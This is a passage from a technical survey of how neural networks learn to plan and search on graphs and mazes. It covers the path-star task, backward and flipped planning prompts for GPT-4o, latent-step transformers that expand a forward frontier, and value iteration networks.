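The first step is hard to learn even when the shortcut is unavailable. In experiments that asked for the first step alone, with no later tokens to copy, GPT-2 Large scored close to chance, at 50.2% with two arms and 10.4% with ten, and none of Frydenlund's smaller models learned the step either. The shortcut matters because the model copies the later tokens instead of learning the rest of the route from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan hold this view, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the mechanism in the same way.

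Frydenlund then examined why the goal alone is too little to learn from, and found causes other than teacher forcing. The main experiments used small left-to-right transformers, two million training graphs, paths of five nodes and eleven training runs per setting. With shuffled edges, every run learned to write the path from the goal, but none learned to write it from the start. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and shuffled only the arms, all runs succeeded with two arms, 36% with three, and 9% with four or five. Every run succeeded when the start and goal were also placed before the edge list, where the edge positions could attend to them. Moving the goal forward made no difference when all the edges were shuffled.

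Overfitting also contributed to the failure. A random training graph almost never appears twice, so the model can fit its examples through accidental associations between the goal and other nodes. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with different goals, which reduced overfitting in the left-to-right model, but that model still never solved the shuffled task. An encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole prompt in both directions before writing from left to right, then learned the three-arm task in up to 45% of runs. This model was also trained with teacher forcing, so teacher forcing alone does not make the task unlearnable.

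Frydenlund also wrote a solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers, which proves that a left-to-right transformer can represent one. The obstacle is therefore training, not capacity. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimization. Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends to tasks where the model doesn't have to rebuild a graph from shuffled edges.

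Brinkmann and colleagues trained a network to find paths in trees. It learned to write each path from the root under ordinary next-token training, even though its edges were shuffled, as they are in the path-star task. This probably worked because the trees branched along the path, so the network could learn the easy choices near the goal first. In the path-star task, the only choice is at the start, a full arm's length from the goal, so there are no easier choices to learn first.

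### Training a model to write from the start

Several changes to training let models learn to write a path from the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the earlier path tokens with blanks so that the model must predict the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large then scored between 97.8% and 99.9% on four of six graph shapes, but zero with twenty arms or with paths of twenty nodes. GPT-Mini learned only the smallest graphs, and Mamba learned none. In one case they tracked, GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, which fits their hypothesis that it learned to work back from the goal.

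The Belief State Transformer adds a second encoder, which reads the end of a sequence backward. During training, the model is given the beginning and end of a sequence with a gap between them, and predicts both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. The second prediction trains it to find what comes before a known stretch of path. At test time the second encoder gets an empty input, and the model writes from the start as usual. Hu and colleagues report that it solved graphs with two arms of five nodes, five arms of five, and two arms of twenty. When either the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction was removed, the model could only guess.

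Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, hid a random share of the tokens in each sequence and trained a model to predict them from the rest. The model scored 100% on the path-star task, while one trained the ordinary way scored 50%, the same as guessing. Adding a reversed copy of each sequence to ordinary training gave only 49%, so seeing the tokens in both orders was evidently not enough to teach the first step.

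In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe Trelawney, a method that changes only the training data. It copies a later piece of the path and inserts it, between two special markers, just before the first step. In the three-arm example, the model would write 4, then 2 as a subgoal, then 8, 2, 7. The subgoal is one edge back from the goal and the first step is one edge back from the subgoal, so each prediction takes at most one lookup. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on a mixture of original and altered examples. The model solved graphs with two, five and twenty arms of five nodes, even when it wrote no subgoal at test time. With two arms of ten nodes, it scored near 50% without a subgoal, and writing one first raised the best score to 91%.

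### Whether the failure still stands

Plain next-token prediction does not always fail on small graphs. Thankaraj and colleagues used it to fine-tune the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which solved the two-arm and five-arm graphs with five nodes per path. The model stayed at chance on graphs with twenty arms (5%) and on graphs with two arms of ten nodes (50%), but solved both when trained with subgoals. The 1-billion-parameter version failed on all four shapes under plain training. Pretraining may have helped the larger model, since Bachmann and Nagarajan had warned that a model with suitable prior experience might find the right operation quickly.

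Other recent work focuses on the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several objectives, and only predicting the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms and path length five. Models trained to predict several future tokens at once failed on these graphs, even with four prediction heads. However, *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that predicting several tokens works better than ordinary training on such tasks, and that removing the shortcut can't fully explain the improvement.

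So the failure still holds for small models trained from scratch on shuffled edges, and for the larger graphs at every size that Thankaraj and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction rules out planning. A model allowed to write out its working before its answer could also avoid the hard step by writing the arm starting from the goal and then copying it in reverse, much like the two-stage network in Yang and colleagues' proof.

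### Asking a language model to plan backward

The models in the path-star experiments were trained on the task. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) instead prompted existing language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a few worked examples and tested them on three kinds of problem. In graph planning, the model had to find the shortest path, always five nodes long, in a graph of 10 or 12 nodes. In array transformation, it had to turn one list of integers into another with operations such as "reverse" and "shift left". In Blocksworld, it had to rearrange four coloured blocks.

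Many planning problems are easier to solve from one end than from the other. Ren and colleagues measured this difference on graph problems by counting the steps breadth-first search needed from each end, where each step extends the whole frontier by one hop. GPT-4o generally planned better in a given direction when the search from that end needed fewer steps. But its backward plans were consistently less successful than its forward plans, so asking it to plan backward was a poor way to take advantage of problems that were easier from the goal.

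Flipping the problem worked better. The prompt swaps the start and the goal, the model plans forward, and it then reverses the result. On a directed graph, the model first has to reverse every edge. In Blocksworld, it has to invert each action, so that "put yellow on red" becomes "unstack yellow from red".

The table gives GPT-4o's success rates in percent. The model made up to six attempts per problem, then chose its own final answer. The graph and array figures are averages over three settings of 200 trials each.

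| Task | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward and backward mixed | Forward and flipped mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected graphs | 87.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| Directed graphs | 68.3 | 29.7 | 68.2 | 74.7 | 85.0 |
| Array transformation | 67.5 | 62.2 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| Blocksworld | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 48.5 |

Flipping recovered most or all of the loss from backward planning, but on its own it was no better than forward planning. Mixing forward and flipped attempts beat forward planning by 0.5 to 17.5 percentage points across the ten settings, because it gave the model more varied candidates to choose from and let some attempts start from the easier end.

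Ren and colleagues conjecture that language models plan worse backward because they write from left to right and learn from text that mostly reasons forward. The layout of the prompt probably contributes too. For a directed graph, each line lists the nodes that one node points to, so a forward planner finds all of a node's successors on one line, while a backward planner has to scan every line for predecessors. For an undirected graph, each line lists all of a node's neighbours, and the backward penalty was much smaller (11 points against 39).

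In Blocksworld, a goal may specify only some of the blocks' positions, such as "red block on orange block". To flip the problem, the model has to invent positions for the other blocks. Flipped planning scored five points below forward planning.

GPT-4o also had some success at picking the easier direction, choosing the one with the shorter search 78.5% of the time on undirected graphs and 60.5% on directed ones. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on directed graphs and Blocksworld, where mixing in flipped attempts helped them too. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

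### Writing order and internal search

A model that writes a path starting from the goal does not necessarily search backward internally. In the goal-first version of the path-star task, the network writes a backward chain but never has to chain lookups internally. The network of Brinkmann and colleagues climbed from the goal internally but wrote the path from the root. When asked for a backward plan, GPT-4o may have found the path by forward expansion and then written it in reverse. Ren and colleagues measured only its finished plans, which could have come from a search in either direction.

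A model's success at writing a path from the start also doesn't show which method it used internally. One of Frydenlund's RASP programs starts at the last node of every arm, carries that node's label back to the arm's first step, and picks the first step whose label matches the goal. Another joins stretches of path so that their length doubles in each round. Both would produce the same correct output, and neither follows a single chain back from the goal.

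The order of writing is harder to control in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and can fill it in in any order. Such a model could write the goal end of an arm first and use those tokens as a scratchpad. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) prevents this by requiring the model to output only the second node of the path. A model that passes this test on new graphs has to connect the goal to the first step internally, but researchers would still need probes or activation patching to tell which end it started from.

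## Graph-search transformers that spread out from the starting node

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) ran tests of this kind on small transformers and found one that expands forward from the starting node. Each problem lists the edges of a directed graph in random order, as premises such as "A is B". A question then names a root and two candidate nodes. Exactly one candidate is reachable from the root, and the network must identify it. The training problems had paths of three to six hops, and the harder test problems had seven to twelve.

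A planner could solve this task by expanding forward from the root or by chaining backward from both candidates.

### Five versions of one network

Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on the same 400,000 problems, each from random weights. The versions differ in what they do between reading the question and answering it. The direct version answers immediately. The chain-of-thought version first writes out the shortest path, as its training examples did. The pause-token version first reads six copies of a learned filler token, which carry no information about the problem but give the network more positions to compute in.

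The other two versions are latent reasoners. Instead of generating words, they take six steps in which the network's output vector becomes its next input. The first vector is *z*₁ = N(*h*), where *h* is the last layer's output at the end of the prompt and N is a normalization. The network processes *z*₁ as though it were another token, and its normalized output at that position is *z*₂. This repeats up to *z*₆. The full-latent version can attend to the prompt when it generates its answer. The bottleneck-latent version can attend to the prompt while it computes the six vectors, but must then answer from those vectors alone.

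The latent versions learned only from questions and answers. Without intermediate steps, their training examples did not prescribe a search direction, unlike the examples in the proofs by Yang and colleagues and by Ma and Sojoudi.

| Version | Accuracy on 3–6 hops | Accuracy on 7–12 hops | Match with forward frontier | Local shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest, and varies between training runs | Well below the latent versions | Almost none | Edges into the candidates |
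| Chain-of-thought | High, but falls as paths lengthen | Lowest | Some | Edges around the root's successors |
| Pause-token | Just below the latent versions | Well below the latent versions | Almost none | Edges into the candidates |
| Full-latent | Nearly perfect | Second highest | Clear | Little effect |
| Bottleneck-latent | Nearly perfect | Highest | Clearest | Little effect |

### Shortcuts in the other versions

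In the training graphs, the right candidate tended to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one, so a network could often guess well without following any path. To test whether networks did this, Cheng and Zhang built pairs of problems with the same path and the same answer. They redirected one or two irrelevant edges to the right candidate in one problem and to the wrong candidate in the other. The change strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token versions, but had a much smaller effect on the latent versions and hardly any on the chain-of-thought version.

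The chain-of-thought version, which writes its proofs forward from the root, relied on a different clue. When the root had two successors, it tended to step to the one with fewer incoming and more outgoing edges. On problems where this clue favored the wrong successor, its accuracy fell on both the first step and the final answer, while the accuracy of the other four versions changed little.

Cheng and Zhang generated the long test problems with a different program, which builds one path to each candidate and sends all the extra edges to nodes off those paths. Both candidates therefore have exactly one incoming edge, which removes the clue that the direct and pause-token versions had used. The low accuracy of these versions on long problems may be due to the missing clue as well as to the longer search.

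### Comparing internal states with a frontier

To look for forward expansion, Cheng and Zhang first computed the frontier that such a search would have at each depth. The frontier starts as *F*₀ = {*r*}, where *r* is the root, and *F*_(*d*+1) contains every node with an incoming edge from a node in *F*_*d*. For example, the edges *r*→*a*, *r*→*b* and *a*→*b* give *F*₁ = {*a*, *b*} and *F*₂ = {*b*}. Node *b* is in both because one path from *r* to *b* has one edge and another has two.

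They then used representational similarity analysis. For many pairs of problems, they measured how much the network's vectors differed at a given step and how much the frontiers differed at a given depth, then correlated the two sets of differences. If the vectors track the frontier, problems with similar frontiers should produce similar vectors. Repeating this for every step and depth gives a grid of correlations. In a forward search, the best-matching step should get later as depth increases.

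Cheng and Zhang summarize each grid with a score that they call diagonality:

(*S*_forward − *S*_fixed) / (*S*_top − *S*_fixed)

For each depth, they rank the steps from 0 (worst match) to 1 (best match). *S*_top is the sum of the best ranks at each depth. *S*_fixed is the highest total from using the same step at every depth, and *S*_forward is the highest total from a sequence of steps that never goes back to an earlier one. Suppose three steps have ranks (1, ½, 0) at the first depth, (0, 1, ½) at the second and (0, ½, 1) at the third. Then *S*_top is 3, *S*_fixed is 2 and *S*_forward is 3, so the score is 1. If the three sets of ranks came in the opposite order, *S*_forward would drop to 2 and the score to 0.

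The bottleneck-latent version had the highest and most consistent diagonality, followed by the full-latent version. The gap between these two and the others was clearest on long problems. Diagonality measures only the order of the matches, so a network could score well even if each match were weak.

In the same analysis, Cheng and Zhang found no consistent match with a backward search in any version, but this result is less informative. They started the backward frontier from both candidates and pooled the predecessors into one set, which doesn't record which candidate each node leads to. Once the search reaches the root, the set contains it whichever candidate is right, so a network that stored only this set could not answer the question. A working backward search would have to keep the two sets apart or follow just one candidate, and a comparison with the pooled set could miss it.

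### Swapped edges and transplanted vectors

Interventions give better evidence about direction. Cheng and Zhang swapped the destinations of two edges at the same depth in separate chains. For example, one chain might run from the root *r* through *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on to the candidate *a*₈, and the other from *s* through *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on to the candidate *b*₈. Swapping at the fourth edge replaces *a*₃→*a*₄ and *b*₃→*b*₄ with *a*₃→*b*₄ and *b*₃→*a*₄. The root then leads to *b*₈ instead of *a*₈, but every node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges.

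They ran the network on both graphs, then replaced the vector at one step of the original run with the vector from the same step of the altered run. The network then computed its remaining steps using the original graph. If a forward search has not yet reached the fourth edge, its frontier is the same in both runs and the replacement should have no effect. If it has passed that edge, the replacement vector should contain a node such as *b*₅, from which the original edges lead to *b*₈, and the network should change its answer.

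In the bottleneck-latent version, transplanted vectors from early steps changed the answer when the swap was close to the root, and swaps farther along the path took effect only at later steps. A backward search would show the opposite order, because it would reach the edges near the candidates first. The transplants therefore support forward expansion without relying on the weak backward comparison. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent version and absent in the pause-token version.

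The network can answer questions with twelve hops in six steps, so it does not advance exactly one hop per step. Cheng and Zhang call this a "soft" loop. The bottleneck-latent version kept its accuracy on long problems with five or seven steps instead of six. The full-latent version was sensitive to losing a step, and the pause-token version was sensitive to gaining one.

The network expanded forward on these test graphs even though a backward search would not have branched, since each node on a candidate's path has at most one predecessor. But the network had learned its method on the training graphs, which came from a different generator.

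### One round of the search

Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of the bottleneck-latent version that carry out the search. Its four layers contain 20 components, of which 16 are attention heads and 4 are feed-forward networks. They replaced a component's output during the latent steps with its average output, and kept the replacement if the network still mostly made the same choices. They repeated this until they could replace no more components, which left eight intact.

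On new problems with 7 to 12 hops, a reduced network with only the eight components made the same choice as the full network 90.9% of the time. Agreement was 52.7% with only the other twelve components and 55.8% with random sets of eight. Guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%. The reduced network also reproduced the transplant effect. For swaps at the fourth depth of eight-hop problems, transplants raised the rate of changed answers by up to 63.9 percentage points in the reduced network and 69.9 in the full one.

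As an example of one round, suppose the graph contains *r*→*a*, *r*→*b*, *a*→*c* and *b*→*d*, and the current vector represents *a* and *b*.

1. An attention head in the fourth layer finds the premises whose left-hand side is *a* or *b*.
2. The head copies their right-hand sides, *c* and *d*.
3. The layer's feed-forward network and the residual stream combine these nodes with the existing state to form the next vector.
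4. Heads in the same layer compare the state with the two candidates and write evidence for one of them into the vector.

The head in the first two steps matches the beginning of an edge and copies its end, the reverse of a deduction head in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network. Cheng and Zhang established its role by changing one side of a premise at a time. An attention head's "keys" help determine which positions it attends to, and its "values" determine what it copies from them. Changing a premise's left-hand side affected the answer mainly through the keys, while changing its right-hand side did so mainly through the values.

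For the third step, they altered the head's output. The next query and the final answer shifted strongly towards the altered path when the feed-forward network could respond to the change, and less when they froze it. The shift that remained with the network frozen must have passed through the residual stream. Altering the feed-forward network alone did almost nothing.

The matching in the fourth step depends on both the state and the candidates. Replacing the head's query with one from a search that started at *s*, the other chain's root, reduced the network's preference for the right candidate. Replacing the candidates' keys with keys from a graph in which the two candidates were swapped also reduced it. Making both replacements at once restored the preference, as expected if the network matches the query against the keys.

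This last experiment also suggests that the search may not be purely forward. The candidates' keys reflect how each candidate is connected to the graph, so some of that information must reach the candidates' positions while the network reads the prompt, before the latent steps begin. Cheng and Zhang removed components only from the latent steps, not from the reading stage. The network may therefore do some backward work from the candidates first, which could help explain how six steps cover twelve hops. Their results show that the latent steps expand forward, but not that forward expansion covers all twelve hops.

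The evidence also comes from small networks on one artificial task. It is strongest for the bottleneck-latent version, which has to pass everything it learns about the graph through six vectors. Cheng and Zhang leave open whether larger pretrained models would search the same way.

### Holding a frontier in one vector

A frontier may contain many nodes, but each latent step produces a single vector. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) show how one vector can represent many nodes. They studied Coconut, the training method that introduced this kind of latent step, on similar questions with two candidates.

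In their construction, each node *v* has its own vector **u**_*v*, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Let *V*_*c* be the set of nodes reachable from the root within *c* steps. After *c* latent steps, the network's vector is

(1/√|*V*_*c*|) × the sum of **u**_*v* over all *v* in *V*_*c*

where |*V*_*c*| is the number of nodes in the set. This "superposition" keeps every node that the search has reached, whereas Cheng and Zhang's *F*_*d* contains only the nodes at the end of a path with exactly *d* edges.

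In the example above, the vector after one step is (**u**_*r* + **u**_*a* + **u**_*b*)/√3, where *r* is the root and *a* and *b* are its successors. Its inner product with each of those three nodes' vectors is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and with any other node's vector it is 0. The second step adds *c* and *d*, so the inner product with each of the five reached nodes' vectors is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The network answers with the candidate whose vector has the larger inner product with the final vector.

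A transformer needs only two layers to spread out from the starting node. The first layer copies the two ends of each edge into one position. In the second, the current vector matches every edge that begins at a reached node, and attention adds the nodes at the other ends. A feed-forward network then removes faint traces of other nodes and gives the reached nodes equal weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that this construction answers every question once the number of latent steps exceeds the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes). For a transformer of fixed depth that writes ordinary tokens, the number of steps in the best known guarantee grows with the square of the number of nodes.

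They also trained a two-layer network from scratch on questions with three or four hops. It solved nearly all of them, while a two-layer chain-of-thought network solved about 75% and a twelve-layer one 83%. At the first latent step, edges leaving a reached node received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, but edges on the right path still averaged 2.23. The later steps therefore look more like a search that favours one route than an even spread over the frontier.

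This network's training helped determine the direction of its search. In stage *i*, the network took *i* latent steps and was trained to predict the *i*th node on the path from the root, so it was trained on the nodes in forward order. A variant trained to predict a random node exactly *i* hops from the root learned a similar search. The forward order in Cheng and Zhang's latent networks is more surprising, because those networks were never trained to predict intermediate nodes.

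### Frontier patterns that don't affect the answer

Zhu and colleagues' evidence from trained networks is attention scores and inner products, which don't show that the network depends on the frontier. Two studies from 2026 found that similar patterns can have little effect on the answer.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of GPT-2, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. One was a Coconut model, and a control went through the same training stages but read learned filler tokens instead of its own output vectors. Both put more and more weight on the nodes that lead to the target, a pattern that earlier work had taken as a sign of breadth-first search. A third model kept the fed-back vectors but went through the training stages out of order, and its weight on those nodes started high and fell with depth. The pattern evidently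 depended more on the training stages than on the latent steps.

Removing the latent steps lowered the Coconut model's accuracy on graph questions only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Patching in vectors from a run on a different problem strongly affected the answer at the prompt's positions but had no effect at the latent positions. The latent steps still had some influence. When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the directions in the vectors to which the model's loss was most sensitive, the answer changed more often than when they amplified random directions. The effect of removing the latent steps also depends on the task. On arithmetic problems, it cut a Coconut model's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

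In *The Illusion of Superposition*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found the same weakness in four pretrained models that they fine-tuned with Coconut. Removing the latent steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already the most prominent node before the first hop, which suggests that the model computed it while processing the prompt and then retained it.

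Models trained from scratch behaved differently. Their vectors gave most weight to the right next node and some to its alternatives, and the models needed the latent steps. Without those steps, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 91.2% to 34.1% in a twelve-layer model. Both results are below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, so removing the steps probably disrupted the models' output in other ways too, and the drop overstates how much information the vectors carried.

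Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that the width of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and vectors of 768 numbers reached 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and vectors of 320 numbers reached 72.4%. Wider vectors would help if each one has to hold many nodes at once.

These objections apply more to Zhu and colleagues' evidence than to Cheng and Zhang's. Cheng and Zhang trained their network from scratch, without stages that taught the nodes in order, and the frontier pattern did not appear in their pause-token control. Their transplants also changed the network's answers. Pretraining may well explain the difference, since a pretrained model has already learned other ways to use the prompt, but no experiment has varied only pretraining.

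### Search from every node at once

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes a transformer that builds up a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph at the same time, rather than starting from either end of the path. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and every position could attend to every other. Its task was to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal, which it learned to do almost perfectly when the training graphs were designed to make shortcuts useless.

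Each layer merges sets. If node *u*'s set includes *v*, the position for *u* can copy *v*'s set and add it to its own. On a path of eight edges, from *n*0 to *n*8, the best possible merges would go like this:

| Layer | What *n*0's position copies | Farthest node in *n*0's set | Farthest node in *n*4's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The edge from *n*0 to *n*1 | *n*1 | *n*5 |
| 2 | *n*1's set | *n*2 | *n*6 |
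| 3 | *n*2's set | *n*4 | *n*8 |
| 4 | *n*4's set | *n*8 | *n*8 |

The distance doubles with each merge because the copied set has also been growing. Extending one set by a single hop per layer would take eight layers instead of four. The register tokens in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network use a related shortcut when they join stretches of path.

The same method works with the arrows reversed. Each position would then store the nodes that can reach it, and *n*8's set would grow to include *n*7, *n*6, *n*4 and finally *n*0. The researchers note that the network might use either form. Both forms grow sets around every node, not just the start or the goal, so neither is forward or backward search in the usual sense. If only the goal changed, most of the sets could stay the same.

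To find the merges, the researchers changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the output. They then altered node labels and positions in the prompt to see what information each important attention step depended on. In 2,000 test problems, they looked for an unbroken series of merges that carried every node on the path to the output. They found one in almost all problems for the trained networks, but not for an untrained one. The analysis discarded attention steps that did not fit the proposed method, so the network may also use other methods.

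The trained network often fell short of doubling because many of its merges copied a smaller set than the largest one available. It had more layers than its graphs required, so training did not require every merge to be as large as possible. This may be why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer. Learning also became harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help.

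The distance covered can grow even faster with each layer in undirected graphs. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can tell which nodes are connected in any graph with a diameter of up to 3^*L*. Suppose every node's set covers one hop in all directions. The sets of *n*0 and *n*2 overlap at *n*1, so *n*0 can copy *n*2's set and reach *n*3. Two layers would be enough for the eight-edge path because they cover nine hops. This method fails in a directed graph, where two nodes may both lead to a third without either leading to the other.

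Ye and colleagues also found a shortcut like the ones in Cheng and Zhang's networks, in which the model judges whether nodes are connected by how many edges each has. A two-layer transformer was almost perfect on random graphs of 20 nodes but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. They proved that training graphs too wide for the model's layers push their simplified transformer towards this shortcut. When they trained only on graphs narrow enough for the layers, both the simplified and standard transformers learned the real method.

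### What depth adds to a forward search

Ma and Sojoudi prove that the number of layers limits a search that starts at the root. On a dense graph with *N* nodes, even finding an unvisited successor with one layer requires the product of the model's number of attention heads, vector width and numerical precision to grow at least as fast as *N*². With two layers, a product that grows as *N* log *N* is enough for a complete depth-first search, because the extra layer can join the edges first.

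More layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. With *k* layers (*k* ≥ 3), it can check whether any unvisited successor of the current node lies on a path that reaches the goal within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) hops. That is two hops for three layers, three for four, five for five and nine for six. The network would therefore need six layers to detect the goal from the root of the eight-edge path. The first layer joins the edges, and the second collects each node's immediate successors. The next three extend these sets to two, four and eight hops, and the last one chooses a move.

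This look-ahead runs forward, because the sets grow along outgoing edges and don't depend on the goal. The network compares them with the goal only in the last layer. If no successor passes the test, the network falls back on ordinary depth-first search. Because the test checks only whether the goal is within range, the network may choose a longer route when several successors pass.

The look-ahead result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi's proof of learning covers only the two-layer network, which doesn't look ahead.

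## Maze solvers that spread value from the goal or fill in dead ends

Moves in an ordinary maze are reversible, so each cell's successors are also its predecessors, and a planner can search from either end. Some researchers have built networks whose layers are structured as a search outward from the goal. Others have trained networks without that structure, and the best-studied of these seems to start from neither end.

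### Value iteration

Value iteration computes the worth of every state by repeated value backup. In each sweep, it applies the same update to all states:

*V*_(*n*+1)(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the sum over *s*′ of *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*_*n*(*s*′) ]

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a maze, taking a given action from a given cell always leads to the same cell, so the sum is the value of that cell.

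For example, take a corridor of five cells with the goal in cell 5. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other moves earn nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. All values start at zero.

| Sweeps completed | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

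After *k* sweeps, only cells within *k* steps of the goal have any value. A backward search that extended its whole frontier at each hop would have reached the same cells after *k* hops. Value iteration is therefore a form of backward chaining here, although it doesn't stop on reaching the agent. The agent's position matters only at the end, when the agent picks the best-scoring move from its cell.

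This depends on where the rewards are. If every step gave a reward of -0.01, all the values would change in the first sweep, and only the effect of the goal's reward would still spread one cell at a time.

### Building the update into a network

In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built this update from the standard parts of an image-processing network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. In a Value Iteration Network (VIN), each action has one 3×3 grid of weights for the rewards in and around a cell, and another for the values there. To score a move to the right, the network could put a weight of 1 on the right-hand neighbour's reward, 0.9 on its value, and 0 everywhere else. The highest score among the actions becomes the cell's new value. The network feeds the new values back in with the same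 rewards and repeats the process *K* times.

Training determines the weights in these grids, the reward map and the final layer that turns scores into a move. A small convolutional network produces the reward map from an image of the obstacles and the goal. The designers fixed the rest: the alternation of weighted sums and maximums, the use of the same weights at every cell and in every round, and the number of rounds, *K*. Tamar and colleagues set *K* in proportion to the size of the grid so that information from the goal could reach every other cell.

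The design also rules out forward expansion from the agent. The image doesn't show where the agent is, and the network uses the agent's position only after the last round, to select the action scores at that cell. The network still has to learn to assign a high reward to the goal and to make value fall with distance. But a wave that starts from the goal is weaker evidence about what networks learn by themselves than the climb in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network, which had no such structure built in.

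The design worked well on new maps. Tamar and colleagues trained VINs and two ordinary convolutional networks to imitate optimal moves on grids with random obstacles, then tested whether the networks could reach the goal on maps not used in training. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal without a collision.

| Grid | VIN | Five-layer convolutional network | Network with map-wide filters |
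|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| 16×16 | 99.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| 28×28 | 97.0 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

The gap was even wider when the networks learned by trial and error. On 16×16 grids, the VIN succeeded 82.5% of the time and an ordinary network 33.1%. Part of the VIN's advantage came from reusing the same weights in every round. Using separate weights for each round lowered success on 16×16 grids from 99.3% to 95.6%, and from 98.2% to 91.9% when training used a fifth of the data.

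Tamar and colleagues also tested a VIN on overhead photographs of Mars without obstacle labels, where it found safe routes 84.8% of the time. A conventional planner reached 90.3% using an obstacle detector trained on the true elevations. In a search task over the pages of a children's encyclopedia, the VIN planned on a small graph of categories and made modest gains over a network without the planner. It completed 1,030 of 2,000 searches from the root page, compared with 1,025 for the other network, and 346 of 4,000 from random pages, compared with 304.

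### Checking the learned values

Success on new maps doesn't show that a trained VIN computes correct values. Tamar and colleagues plotted the learned reward and value maps for one sample grid. The rewards were strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The values peaked at the goal and rose towards it around the obstacles, as value iteration would predict.

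In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checked whether, in each cell, every legal move scored higher than every move into a wall. The VIN failed this check in 24.6% of cells. Its value maps also contained false peaks away from the goal, where the agent would get stuck.

Both faults are understandable, because a VIN cannot directly block a move. Its weights are the same at every cell, so value passes through a wall unless the wall's negative reward is large enough to cancel it. Suppose cell 3 of the corridor becomes a wall, and the network gives a reward of −0.5 for entering it but otherwise computes the values as before. Cell 3 still gets a value of 0.9 from cell 4. From cell 2, the move into the wall scores −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.31, which is better than turning back.

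Ishida and Henriques's planner, CALVIN, also predicts whether each action is possible in each cell and multiplies the value of the cell it leads to by that prediction, so almost no value spreads through an impossible move. The share of cells where some illegal move scored as high as a legal one fell to 1.6%. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) likewise attributes the VIN's difficulties to allowing every action in every state. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) had already pointed out that convolution makes the transitions the same everywhere.

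Gated Path Planning Networks, another successor, replaced the maximum over actions with a learned recurrent unit, according to Ishida and Henriques. The maximum is part of what makes the VIN's update a value backup, so there is less reason to assume that the numbers in such a network are values.

These checks show that a trained VIN has a value map that is roughly centred on the goal but contains errors. The VIN for grids has to use this map, because its final layer receives only the action scores at the agent's cell.

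### Recurrent solvers with no built-in search

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) trains recurrent convolutional networks to solve mazes without the help of a reward map or a maximum over actions. Each network receives a picture of a maze, with the start in red and the goal in green, and must colour in the path between them. The training label marks all the path's cells at once, so it doesn't favour a search from either end.

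The networks trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels and were tested on 10,000 mazes of 13×13, where an answer counted as correct only if every pixel was right. A network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes. With five more iterations at test time and no further training, it solved more than 70%. Since the extra iterations helped, the network had presumably learned some step that it could usefully repeat.

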